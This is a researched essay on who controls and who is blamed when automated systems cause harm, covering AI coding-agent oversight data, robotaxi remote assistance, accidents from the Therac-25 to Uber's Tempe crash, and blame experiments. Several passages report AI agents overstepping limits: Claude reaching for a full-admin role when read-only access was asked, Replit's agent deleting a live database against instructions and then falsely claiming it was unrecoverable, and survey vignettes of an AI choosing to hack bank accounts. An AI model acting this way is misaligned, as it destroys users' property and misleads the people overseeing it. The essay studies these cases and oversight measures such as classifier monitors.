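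The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the classifier prevents harm. It is better evidence that manual approval often fails to prevent it, because a person could have refused in each of those harmful manual sessions.

### Giving up oversight or moving it

Anthropic interprets its February figures as showing that users change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience, from approving each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's news report focused more on how little users' interventions had increased.

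The interruption rate nearly doubles, from 5% to 9% of turns, but a typical session has only about four turns. If interruptions are independent, a user who interrupts 9% of turns never interrupts in about 69% of such sessions. Many interruptions also have little to do with oversight. In a sample of 500,000, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases and stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to correct or inform Claude in only about 3% of turns.

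Anthropic's own staff seem to have moved the other way. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have needed to intervene less because Claude had improved, so a change in the number of interventions is not a reliable sign of how carefully people are watching.

The 39% rejection rate for plans is stronger evidence that users still exercise control. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent will do, so a user can foresee the result and object before work begins, whereas a single command may mean nothing to the person approving it. Some users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or want a different style, but they must at least have considered it.

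Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes users who act as consultants, contributing knowledge and preferences, from users who act as approvers, whom the agent involves only when it fails, reaches a risky point or needs permission. The paper lists preventing "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for the approver role. People who review a plan are closer to consultants, while people who click through permission requests are approvers.

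Reviewing an agent's plan doesn't help if the agent departs from it. In one case at Anthropic, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong with the request, but auto mode's classifier detected the mismatch. People can safely shift their attention to plans only if something reliable checks the execution, and in auto mode another AI model from the same company does the checking.

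Users also depend on the agent to consult them. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions are useful if Claude asks them at the right moments, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may not. An agent that is confidently wrong does not stop to ask, so the user gets no question that would prompt them to correct it.

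Users have kept much of their control over what the agent is for but given up most of their control over its individual actions. This is reasonable when the agent works on a program that they can test before release. It is much less safe when the agent messages a customer or deletes data that has no backup, because by the time users review the result, it is too late to undo it.

All these figures come from one company, which sells the product and used its own models to classify much of the data. The June study also leaves out non-interactive use, a substantial share of activity, so it probably overstates how much people take part in the agent's work overall. Anthropic cites some outside research for comparison. In a 2025 survey, Pan and colleagues found that the agents businesses use tend to be simple and supervised by people. Sarkar found that experienced developers are more likely to accept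 code written by an agent, which fits the rise in automatic approval. Researchers can also study SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions with coding agents, without relying on a company's summary.

### What remote staff can do for a robotaxi

A passenger in a robotaxi hands over all the driving. The company's remote staff keep some control and help when the car encounters something unusual. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how this remote assistance works. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that staff can only advise Aurora's driverless trucks, which follow a suggestion only if they find a safe way to do so. The other companies described similar arrangements, except Tesla, which gives its staff more control. The table combines the companies' replies with the transmission delays reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators*,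 by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | No figure given |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the car's own | 100–140 milliseconds; 500 at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 milliseconds |
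| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path, nudge it a short distance; as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | No figure given |
| Waymo | Answer the car's questions or suggest a path | 150 milliseconds from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | 333 milliseconds at worst |

Waymo has also built a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph. As of February, nobody had used it outside training.

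The transmission delay matters less than the time a remote assistant needs to understand the scene and reply. Waymo says in its letter that the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds". That is usually too slow to prevent a collision, and Waymo agrees that its requests for help aren't meant to do so. The assistant has more control over slower decisions, such as whether to go around a parked lorry.

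Waymo describes the remote assistant's role as "advice, not control". In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety expert Phil Koopman (2026) disputes the importance of this distinction, arguing that the test should be whether the car and the remote assistant are acceptably safe together. A case in a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey supports his argument. A Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The car's ability to reject the advice did not prevent this because the car did not detect the mistake.

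### How often remote staff step in

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The ratio has probably changed since, because the fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* argues that the ratio shows the system handles the vast majority of situations without requesting human input. It also contrasts Waymo with China, where regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars but have since loosened the rule.

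The ratio rules out continuous remote driving. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo provides over 400,000 rides in that time, so staff can spend an average of at most about 1.8 minutes on each ride. But the ratio doesn't show that requests are rare. If each request took ten seconds, 70 people working without a pause could answer about 4.2 million a week. Waymo's cars drive a little over four million miles a week, so they could answer roughly one request per mile, though the true rate may be far lower.

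Only the companies know how often their cars ask for help, and all seven refused to tell the senator. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, but said that requests per mile had fallen materially over time and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. This shows that its cars have improved at getting around obstacles, but the percentages don't indicate how many remote interactions there are in total.

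An average would also hide the moments when many cars need help at once. A company with enough staff for an ordinary day could lose control of its fleet at such a moment. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in traffic lanes and in the middle of intersections. Tesla (2026), a competitor, told California's regulator that Waymo designs its cars to request confirmation from remote staff in a blackout. If 1,000 cars each needed ten seconds from one of 70 assistants, the last car would wait more than two minutes, even if every assistant was free at the start.

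Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. This makes a staff shortage less likely, but it also means the size of the service depends partly on how many people are available to help.

California may soon provide better data. Automotive Fleet reports that the state's new rules set licensing and training standards for remote staff and require companies to report system failures and immobilised vehicles. *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, describes a further law that takes effect in July 2028. Companies will have to track response times and report them to the state every quarter. They will also have to let emergency officials shut down or move a car remotely, which gives some control to people who work for neither the maker nor the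 operator. According to the same summary, "remote drivers" must be in the United States and hold American licences. About half of Waymo's assistants are in the Philippines, but Waymo maintains that none of them are drivers.

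## What accident investigations found about who was in control

After a serious accident, a maker has less choice about what to disclose, because investigators can often demand its records and work out who knew what and how many seconds or months they had to act on it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, looks for the probable cause of a crash but does not assign blame. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains that federal law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The agency's findings concern control and causal responsibility. Prosecutors, companies and the public decide separately whom to blame, and they don't always follow the findings.

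### Steamboat boilers

On 25 April 1838 the steamboat Moselle stopped just above Cincinnati to pick up passengers. The captain wanted to pass the city at full speed, so the crew kept the fires burning and held the steam in. As the paddle wheels began to turn, the boilers exploded and killed more than 100 people.

A federal count in 1848 listed about 230 steamboat boiler explosions since 1816, with more than 2,500 deaths, according to the historian John Burke in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966). A steamboat's engineer stood next to the boiler and had several minutes to add water, damp the fire or open the safety valve. Some engineers hung extra weight on the valve to get more speed.

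But they often lacked information. Few boats had a pressure gauge, and people disagreed about why boilers burst. On one popular theory, red-hot iron split water into its elements and the hydrogen exploded, which made an explosion seem like bad luck. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia tested this theory in the 1830s with money from the US Treasury. Its researchers burst small boilers, watched the water through glass windows and measured how iron weakens as it gets hotter. They rejected the hydrogen theory and traced explosions to ordinary causes such as too much pressure, too little water and poor iron.

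After that, it was much harder for a captain or an owner to claim ignorance. A committee of Cincinnati citizens attributed the Moselle explosion to excessive steam pressure and held the captain, who had been killed, responsible. The verdict seems fair, since he could have let the steam out at any time during the stop. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that July.

### The Therac-25

The operator of a Therac-25 radiation machine sat outside a shielded room and could see and hear the patient only through a camera and an intercom. On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, the camera was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

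The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. X-rays need a beam about 100 times stronger, because the equipment that produces and spreads them absorbs most of it. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, quickly changed it to "e" for electron, and started the treatment when the screen showed that the beam was ready. The software needed about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and could miss a correction made during that time. This time, it moved the equipment for electrons into place but left the beam at X-ray strength.

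The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It also indicated that the patient had received far too little radiation. The operator pressed a key to continue, as she usually did when the machine paused. The patient, who had felt something like an electric shock, was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. Later simulations suggested he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescribed dose. He died five months later.

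The operator could not have stopped either overdose once it began. She might have prevented the second by checking on the patient, but she had little reason to check. A therapist at another clinic said that about 40 dose-rate malfunctions occurred on some days, and an operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that her instructors had mentioned "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

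The maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had much more time. A patient in Georgia was severely burned in June 1985, nine months earlier, and the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an unspread electron beam. AECL's engineers said it could not. After another overdose in Ontario that July, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the fault, and told hospitals that its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Leveson and Turner report that AECL's 1983 safety analysis had left out software errors. In November 1985, Canadian regulators asked AECL to make operators restart the machine fully after a dose-rate fault. AECL instead reduced the number of times they could press the "continue" key from five to three.

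AECL told the Tyler hospital that an overdose was impossible and that it knew of no other cases. The hospital put the machine back into service, and four days later the same operator treated a second man, who died within three weeks. This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of use and worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault. They found that it depended on how fast she typed, so an inexperienced operator might never have triggered it.

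An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same error. At the University of Chicago, fuses blew whenever a new class of students began practising on one, because the students edited their entries in unusual ways. The error injured nobody there, because separate electrical circuits stopped the beam from turning on. AECL had left such circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied largely on software for the same protection. That decision, made years before anyone typed the wrong letter, therefore probably mattered more than any other.

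American and Canadian authorities had the machines withdrawn from routine use in 1987 until AECL changed them. AECL settled lawsuits over the accidents out of court, one of them before lawyers could take testimony from the software's only programmer, who had left the company in 1986. No government body ever officially investigated the accidents, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, so the record of what happened inside AECL is incomplete.

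### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX did what its specification required. Boeing had given the aircraft larger engines, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added MCAS, which tilted part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down for up to about ten seconds, and started again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

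Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia about 12 minutes after takeoff on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Indonesia's safety investigators reported in 2019 that a repair shop had miscalibrated the plane's angle-of-attack sensor by about 21 degrees. The captain countered MCAS, the software that was pushing the nose down, more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so they had probably never heard of it.

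The evening before, another crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, had overcome the same fault in the same aircraft. They switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely. But their written report left out important symptoms, so the mechanics and the next crew didn't learn how serious the fault was.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would react correctly within about four seconds. According to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020), one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator years earlier and had described the result as catastrophic. After the Lion Air crash, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, although it had the power to ground the fleet.

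Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed about six minutes after takeoff on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. This was a little over four months after the first accident, and Boeing had by then told pilots how to respond. The crew did switch off the tail motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the tail back by hand. They switched the motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

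Investigators still disagree about parts of this second crash. In their final report, Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS and attributed the faulty sensor reading to an electrical problem. The NTSB agreed that MCAS played a role but thought a bird had probably damaged the sensor. It also objected that the Ethiopians had given too little attention to the crew, who had left the engines at take-off power. On either account, a single faulty sensor could set off a program powerful enough to bring down the aircraft.

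In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines, to resolve a criminal charge of deceiving the regulator. Prosecutors tried one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him. The traditional rule would have held the pilots responsible because MCAS worked as specified, but that rule assumes that operators have the specification.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

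On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB investigators reconstructed the last few seconds in detail from the car's computer records.

| Seconds before impact | What the car's system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
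| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, but did not predict that she would cross the car's path |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently |
| 0.02 | Gave up control as the operator turned the wheel |

Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object even though she was crossing the road steadily. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk unless it had tracked her consistently as a pedestrian. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators had encountered people crossing in the middle of the road and trained for it.

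Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when there was no need. The operator was supposed to deal with real emergencies, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. Even after the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash. Based on the recorded speeds, a rough estimate is that the car would have hit Herzberg at about 17 mph instead of 39 if it had begun braking at its permitted maximum of 0.71 g as soon as it detected the emergency. The real speed would have been higher, because this estimate ignores the time that brakes take to build up force.

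The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which Uber had disabled to avoid possible radar interference. Tests by a British research centre suggested that this system would have avoided the collision or greatly reduced the car's speed. Within months of the crash, Uber had changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's system could run alongside its own.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had looked down for nearly a third of the trip. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Drivers in takeover experiments need 2.7 seconds on average, so an attentive operator would likely, but not certainly, have responded in time.

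Accounts differ on what the backup driver was looking at. The NTSB found that her phone had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip. Her lawyers argued that she was only listening to it and was reading work messages on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). If they were right, she was still not watching the road, but her employer contributed more to her distraction.

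The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators weakly and lacking measures against automation complacency. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely looked at the recordings, and it had no safety division. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

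Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the charging decision to the Yavapai County Attorney (2019). That office found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", as WAMC (2019) reported. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme, according to Meyer (2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, as Houck notes in *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

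### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent made by Replit. He had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. No official body investigated, so this account comes from public posts by Lemkin and by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad.

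Lemkin had no time to intervene, because the agent didn't ask before running the commands. His instruction didn't give him reliable control, because it was only text that the model might or might not follow. Replit could have enforced it by blocking the agent's access to live data. Most software companies give programmers a separate copy of the database to protect live data, and did so long before AI agents existed.

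Afterwards the agent's messages included a confession to "panicking" and a statement that Lemkin could not recover the data. He tried anyway and got it back. A model's confession is not evidence of what caused its actions, and Lemkin might have lost his data if he had believed the false statement about recovery.

Masad called the deletion unacceptable, offered Lemkin a refund, and announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. Replit, the agent's maker, had the most control and also accepted most of the responsibility, though it gave up little by offering a refund and an apology.

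### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school next to a Revolutionary Guard base in the town of Minab. Iran counts at least 168 deaths, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), while other reports range from about 150 to 175. Most of the dead were children.

Turse (2026) reported in *Pentagon Report* that early findings from a Pentagon inquiry attributed the strike to an American "targeting error". More than 120 days after the strike, the US government had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school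 strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

The rest comes mainly from unnamed officials. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from people involved in the unpublished review. They blamed old intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) cites a CNN report that commanders had bypassed database warnings that target information was out of date. PressTV is Iranian state media, but Newsweek also reports that the military ignored warnings.

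The role of AI is the most disputed part. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that American officials confirmed the military used the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence data and helps to choose targets and weapons. Its maker, Palantir, says there is no evidence its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, 2026). Sources told Semafor that the neighbouring base was probably on a target list that people had compiled over decades (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Human reviewers would have looked at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

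These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. If the list wrongly marked the school as part of the base, the software may have processed the information correctly and still sent missiles to the school. Palantir could then be right about its software, even if the reviewers relied too much on it by skipping checks that people would once have made.

The reviewers apparently had hours, rather than the seconds that Uber's operator had. How much this helped depends on how many reviewers there were. Newsweek reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. If ten teams had reviewed 1,000 targets around the clock for two days, they would have had about 29 minutes for each. That might be enough time to order a new satellite image of one doubtful building, but not of hundreds. The unpublished findings might include the actual number of teams.

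Nobody has been publicly held responsible. Calling this a responsibility gap would be premature, because the public doesn't know who approved the target or what they had seen. The Pentagon may know both, in which case the problem is a lack of accountability.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, argued in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) that computers make it easier for people to avoid answering for harm. She described four barriers to accountability: spreading responsibility across many people (the problem of "many hands"), treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it.

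Nearly all these accidents had many contributors, a problem of "many hands" that Nissenbaum illustrated with the Therac-25. This can lead people to blame nobody or to blame one contributor too much. At AECL, the number of people involved and the lack of records made it hard to single anyone out. In Tempe, investigators listed the contributions of an operator, a company, a pedestrian and a state agency, but the criminal courts convicted only the operator.

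AECL treated bugs as isolated faults and corrected them one at a time, and a different software error caused another fatal overdose in January 1987. Nissenbaum worried that makers would use the inevitability of bugs as an excuse. Leveson and Turner agree that virtually all complex software has errors, but they conclude that a maker therefore knows in advance that it needs a backup, and can't use the errors to excuse not having one. The NTSB reasoned the same way about Uber, whose unfinished system was bound to misclassify some pedestrians. Yet Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, a look back after 30 years, that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still use. Nissenbaum's worry about bugs doesn't apply to MCAS, which had no bug in the usual sense; Boeing had specified the wrong behaviour.

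The scapegoat barrier fits the newest cases best. People who wrote that Replit's agent had "panicked", or that AI had bombed a school, drew attention away from whoever gave the software its access or approved the target. During the Therac-25 accidents, however, AECL and the hospitals blamed the computer too little for months. They suspected a heating pad, an electrical fault and a patient's reaction to treatment.

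Nissenbaum's fourth barrier is that companies claim the rights of ownership but disclaim responsibility. AECL refused to show its source code to the hospitals that depended on it, which made it harder for them to find the faults. But AECL, Boeing and Uber all paid for deaths or injuries, so owning the software did not free them from liability. Nissenbaum was thinking partly of licences that make the buyer accept a program with all its faults, and these terms matter more in cases of lost data than in cases of death.

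### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the nearest human operator can take undue blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its maker. She named the idea after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and its pilots lost control.

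In a moral crumple zone, an operator has little control but receives most of the blame. The accident cases can be checked for both conditions.

| Case | What the operator could do | Who took the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Moselle | The captain could release the steam | The captain, after his death |
| Therac-25 in Tyler | Nothing once the overdose had begun | Mainly the maker |
| 737 MAX | Switch off the tail motor after a quick diagnosis | The pilots at first, then Boeing |
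| Tempe | Brake, with two to four seconds to respond | The operator in court; Uber paid a settlement |
| Replit | Nothing once the agent had acted | The maker |
| Minab | Not publicly known | Nobody so far |

The Therac-25 operator had as little control as anyone in the table, but the investigators and regulators did not blame her. An organisation that blames its operators may lose its best witnesses. This operator helped Hager find the fault, which she might not have done if the hospital had dismissed her after the first overdose.

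The 737 MAX crashes show that blame can shift from operators to the manufacturer. Afterward, some people in the industry and in Congress suggested that better-trained pilots would have saved the aircraft. This view lost support as investigators published what Boeing had known about pilots' reaction times and what it had left out of the manual. If there had been only one crash and less investigation, the pilots might have kept most of the blame.

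The Tempe crash is the case people most often describe as a moral crumple zone, but the description fits only in part. It fits well in that Vasquez was the only person convicted, although the NTSB found serious failures at Uber. But she did have some control, because her job was to watch the road and an attentive operator could probably have braked in time. The prosecutor's remark that she had "one job and one job only" was fair but incomplete.

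Vasquez's defenders can reply that people are bad at staying attentive for hours while a machine drives. This is a good argument for excusing an operator whose mind wandered, but a weaker one for excusing someone who chose to start a television programme, even if complacency made that choice more tempting. Uber had months in which it could have discovered the streaming by watching its own recordings. The stronger complaint is therefore that the courts let the company off, which holds even if Vasquez was guilty.

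### What accident reports leave out

Investigators study machines that failed, so their reports can't show how often automation prevents harm. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people a year on certain roads, and driverless cars would kill 40, 10 of them in ways no human driver would. Investigators could write 40 reports, and the 10 unusual ones would probably get the most attention. The 60 people saved would not appear in any report, because nobody knows who they are.

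The reports also give little idea of how typical a failure is. Knowing that there were 50,000 earlier trips along the Tempe route helps a little, but one death is too few to estimate a rate. Taken at face value, one death in that many trips is compatible with a rate between about one in 9,000 trips and one in 2 million. Even that range is unreliable, because investigators counted the trips on this route only after someone had died there.

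Many failures never reach an investigator. According to Leveson and Turner, the head of the US government's audit office told Congress in 1989 that the Food and Drug Administration learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions involving medical devices in hospitals. Staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, recorded one Therac-25 injury as "cause unknown" and recognised it as an overdose only a year later, after a second patient had been hurt there. Software failures that injure nobody are even easier to miss. The public heard about Replit's deleted database because Lemkin had a large audience and was posting about the project every day. Another customer might have restored the data and told nobody.

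## Experiments and surveys on whom people blame

After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the person in the car and not the company that built its software. One case can't show whether most people would have done the same, so psychologists describe invented accidents to hundreds of people, changing one detail at a time, and ask who is to blame. The answers help predict how juries, voters and customers will react, but they don't settle who deserves the blame, because most people could agree on a verdict that is unfair to the driver.

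### Drivers and their cars

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and six co-authors (2020) asked Americans about a car with two drivers, one human and one machine. The main driver steers, while the second watches and steps in if the main driver makes a mistake. In some stories, the main driver is on a safe course, but the second swerves and kills a pedestrian. People rated whichever driver had made the mistake about 60 points higher for blame and causal responsibility, on a 100-point scale. It made little difference whether that driver was human or machine.

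In other stories, which were more like the Tempe crash, the main driver was heading for a pedestrian and the second driver did nothing. Both had failed, but in all five studies people blamed the human more than the machine.

| Study | People | Extra blame for the human (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Short descriptions | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Short descriptions | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. A choice between one death and five | 389 | 3.6 |
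| 4. Stories laid out as newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. The fourth study repeated with a nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The first two studies date from 2017, so news coverage of the Tempe crash can't explain their results. In the second, a machine that drove alone and hit the pedestrian scored 75.6 points, while one that did the same with a human watching scored 59.5. A carmaker might therefore escape some blame by keeping a person behind the wheel, even if that person did little to make the car safer.

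Awad and Levine expect juries to be too lenient with carmakers when both drivers fail, and suggest that federal safety rules may be needed to make up for it. Their result is consistent in direction but not in size. The gap between human and machine shrank by three quarters when they repeated the fourth study with a more representative sample. Both scored in the high 60s in the repeat, and a difference of 2.6 points would probably change few verdicts.

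*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) seems to contradict this. Its two studies found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers, however difficult the situation was. But it compared a car that drives itself with a person driving another car, whereas the earlier studies compared two drivers in the same car. People may judge a machine harshly when it drives alone but still blame the human when there is one in the car.

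*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) reports that Zhai and colleagues found people hold the human less responsible as the car does more of the driving, partly because the human seems to have less control. Li and colleagues found that people hold manufacturers and the government more responsible for a crash when an autonomous car causes it than when a human driver does.

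*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people don't assign blame according to control alone. Participants accepted that the driver in the story was less aware of the road and less able to step in, but still mainly blamed the driver, even when the cause was a wandering mind. Elish had this kind of judgment in mind when she described the moral crumple zone.

The researchers had assumed that people should be held less responsible when they are less able. The Tempe case suggested that a wandering mind is a better excuse than a distraction the driver chose. But surveying more people wouldn't show whether that excuse is good enough, because that depends on what it is fair to expect of a driver.

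### Which kinds of responsibility people extend to machines

Someone who blames a machine may mean only that it caused the harm. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, separated eight senses of responsibility in two experiments with about 200 Americans each. Participants read about real defendants in Florida who had asked for release on bail. In the first experiment, an AI program or a person advised the judge. In the second, an AI program or a human judge made the decision. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the program or person from −3 to 3.

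Participants rated humans higher than AI programs on having the task, the authority, the necessary skills and a duty to oversee the outcome. These differences were clear but modest, the smallest being about 0.2 points. Participants rated humans and AI programs about the same on causing the outcome, deserving blame and owing compensation. They praised human judges more than AI programs that made the same decisions, but did not praise human advisers more than AI advisers.

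Participants gave blame and compensation the lowest ratings of all, for humans as well as machines, so they were mostly declining to blame either one. Lima and colleagues suggest that people may not expect anyone to pay compensation for a bad bail decision, or may expect the court or the government to pay it. Participants might answer quite differently if asked about a surgical robot that cut an artery.

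For both humans and machines, participants agreed most with the statement that the decision-maker or adviser should justify what it did. People therefore seem to want accountability even where they don't want to blame anyone. A program could meet part of this demand by listing the factors behind its score, but the list wouldn't explain why the court bought the program, which a defendant might also reasonably want to know.

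Participants also assigned slightly more responsibility when the statements were about protecting the defendant's rights than when they were about preventing new crimes. About 59% of the participants called themselves liberal, compared with a third of Americans, which could have affected their answers about bail.

### Whether people want to punish a machine

Danaher's retribution gap depends on people wanting to punish someone when a machine causes harm. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) tested this with 3,315 Americans in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*. Each participant read about an offence committed by an AI program, a robot or a human in medicine or war, and answered on a scale from 0 to 3.

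| Average rating | AI program or robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the offence | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Should be punished | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Aware of the offence | 0.54 | 1.92 |

People wanted to punish the machines more than half as much as the humans, although they thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done. They also doubted that punishment would work. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the idea that it would deter the machine at −0.75 and the idea that it would satisfy the need for retribution at −0.89. Most opposed letting machines own anything that a court could take away. A smaller survey of 244 people, chosen to match the American population, gave similar results.

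Participants tended to think that a machine could learn from its mistakes, but the strength of this belief was almost uncorrelated with their wish to punish the machine (−0.02). This suggests that they were not using "punish" to mean "repair". The wish to punish was more closely related to the belief that punishment would deter the machine (0.34) or satisfy retribution (0.28).

This supports the first half of Danaher's argument, that people want to punish something even when it is not a suitable target. The experiment did not test his further worry that they would then look for a human scapegoat. Participants also assigned responsibility to the machine's maker and supervisor, but they could not punish the maker first and then say whether they still wanted to punish the machine. Lima and colleagues propose an experiment that would allow this. The averages also hide much disagreement, because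 many participants wanted no punishment for the machine.

### Users, makers and AI agents

An AI agent can choose how to carry out an instruction, which makes it less clear what its user is to blame for. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told people in Britain and the United States about an AI system that hacks into bank accounts to make money. The versions of the story differed in how much of this the user had asked for, and 50 to 60 people read each one. Participants rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so blaming one more did not require blaming the other less.

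| Version | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to hack the accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks for money, and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

The user's blame changed most when the AI chose the method. It did not change further when the AI also came up with the goal, even though a user who never asked for money contributed less than one who did.

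Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. A human who hacked the accounts on an AI's orders scored 87 for blame, compared with 47 for an AI that did so on a human's orders. People seem to excuse a machine for following orders much more readily than they excuse a person, probably because they think a person could have refused. Current AI models often refuse such requests, so this difference may shrink as people get used to machines refusing.

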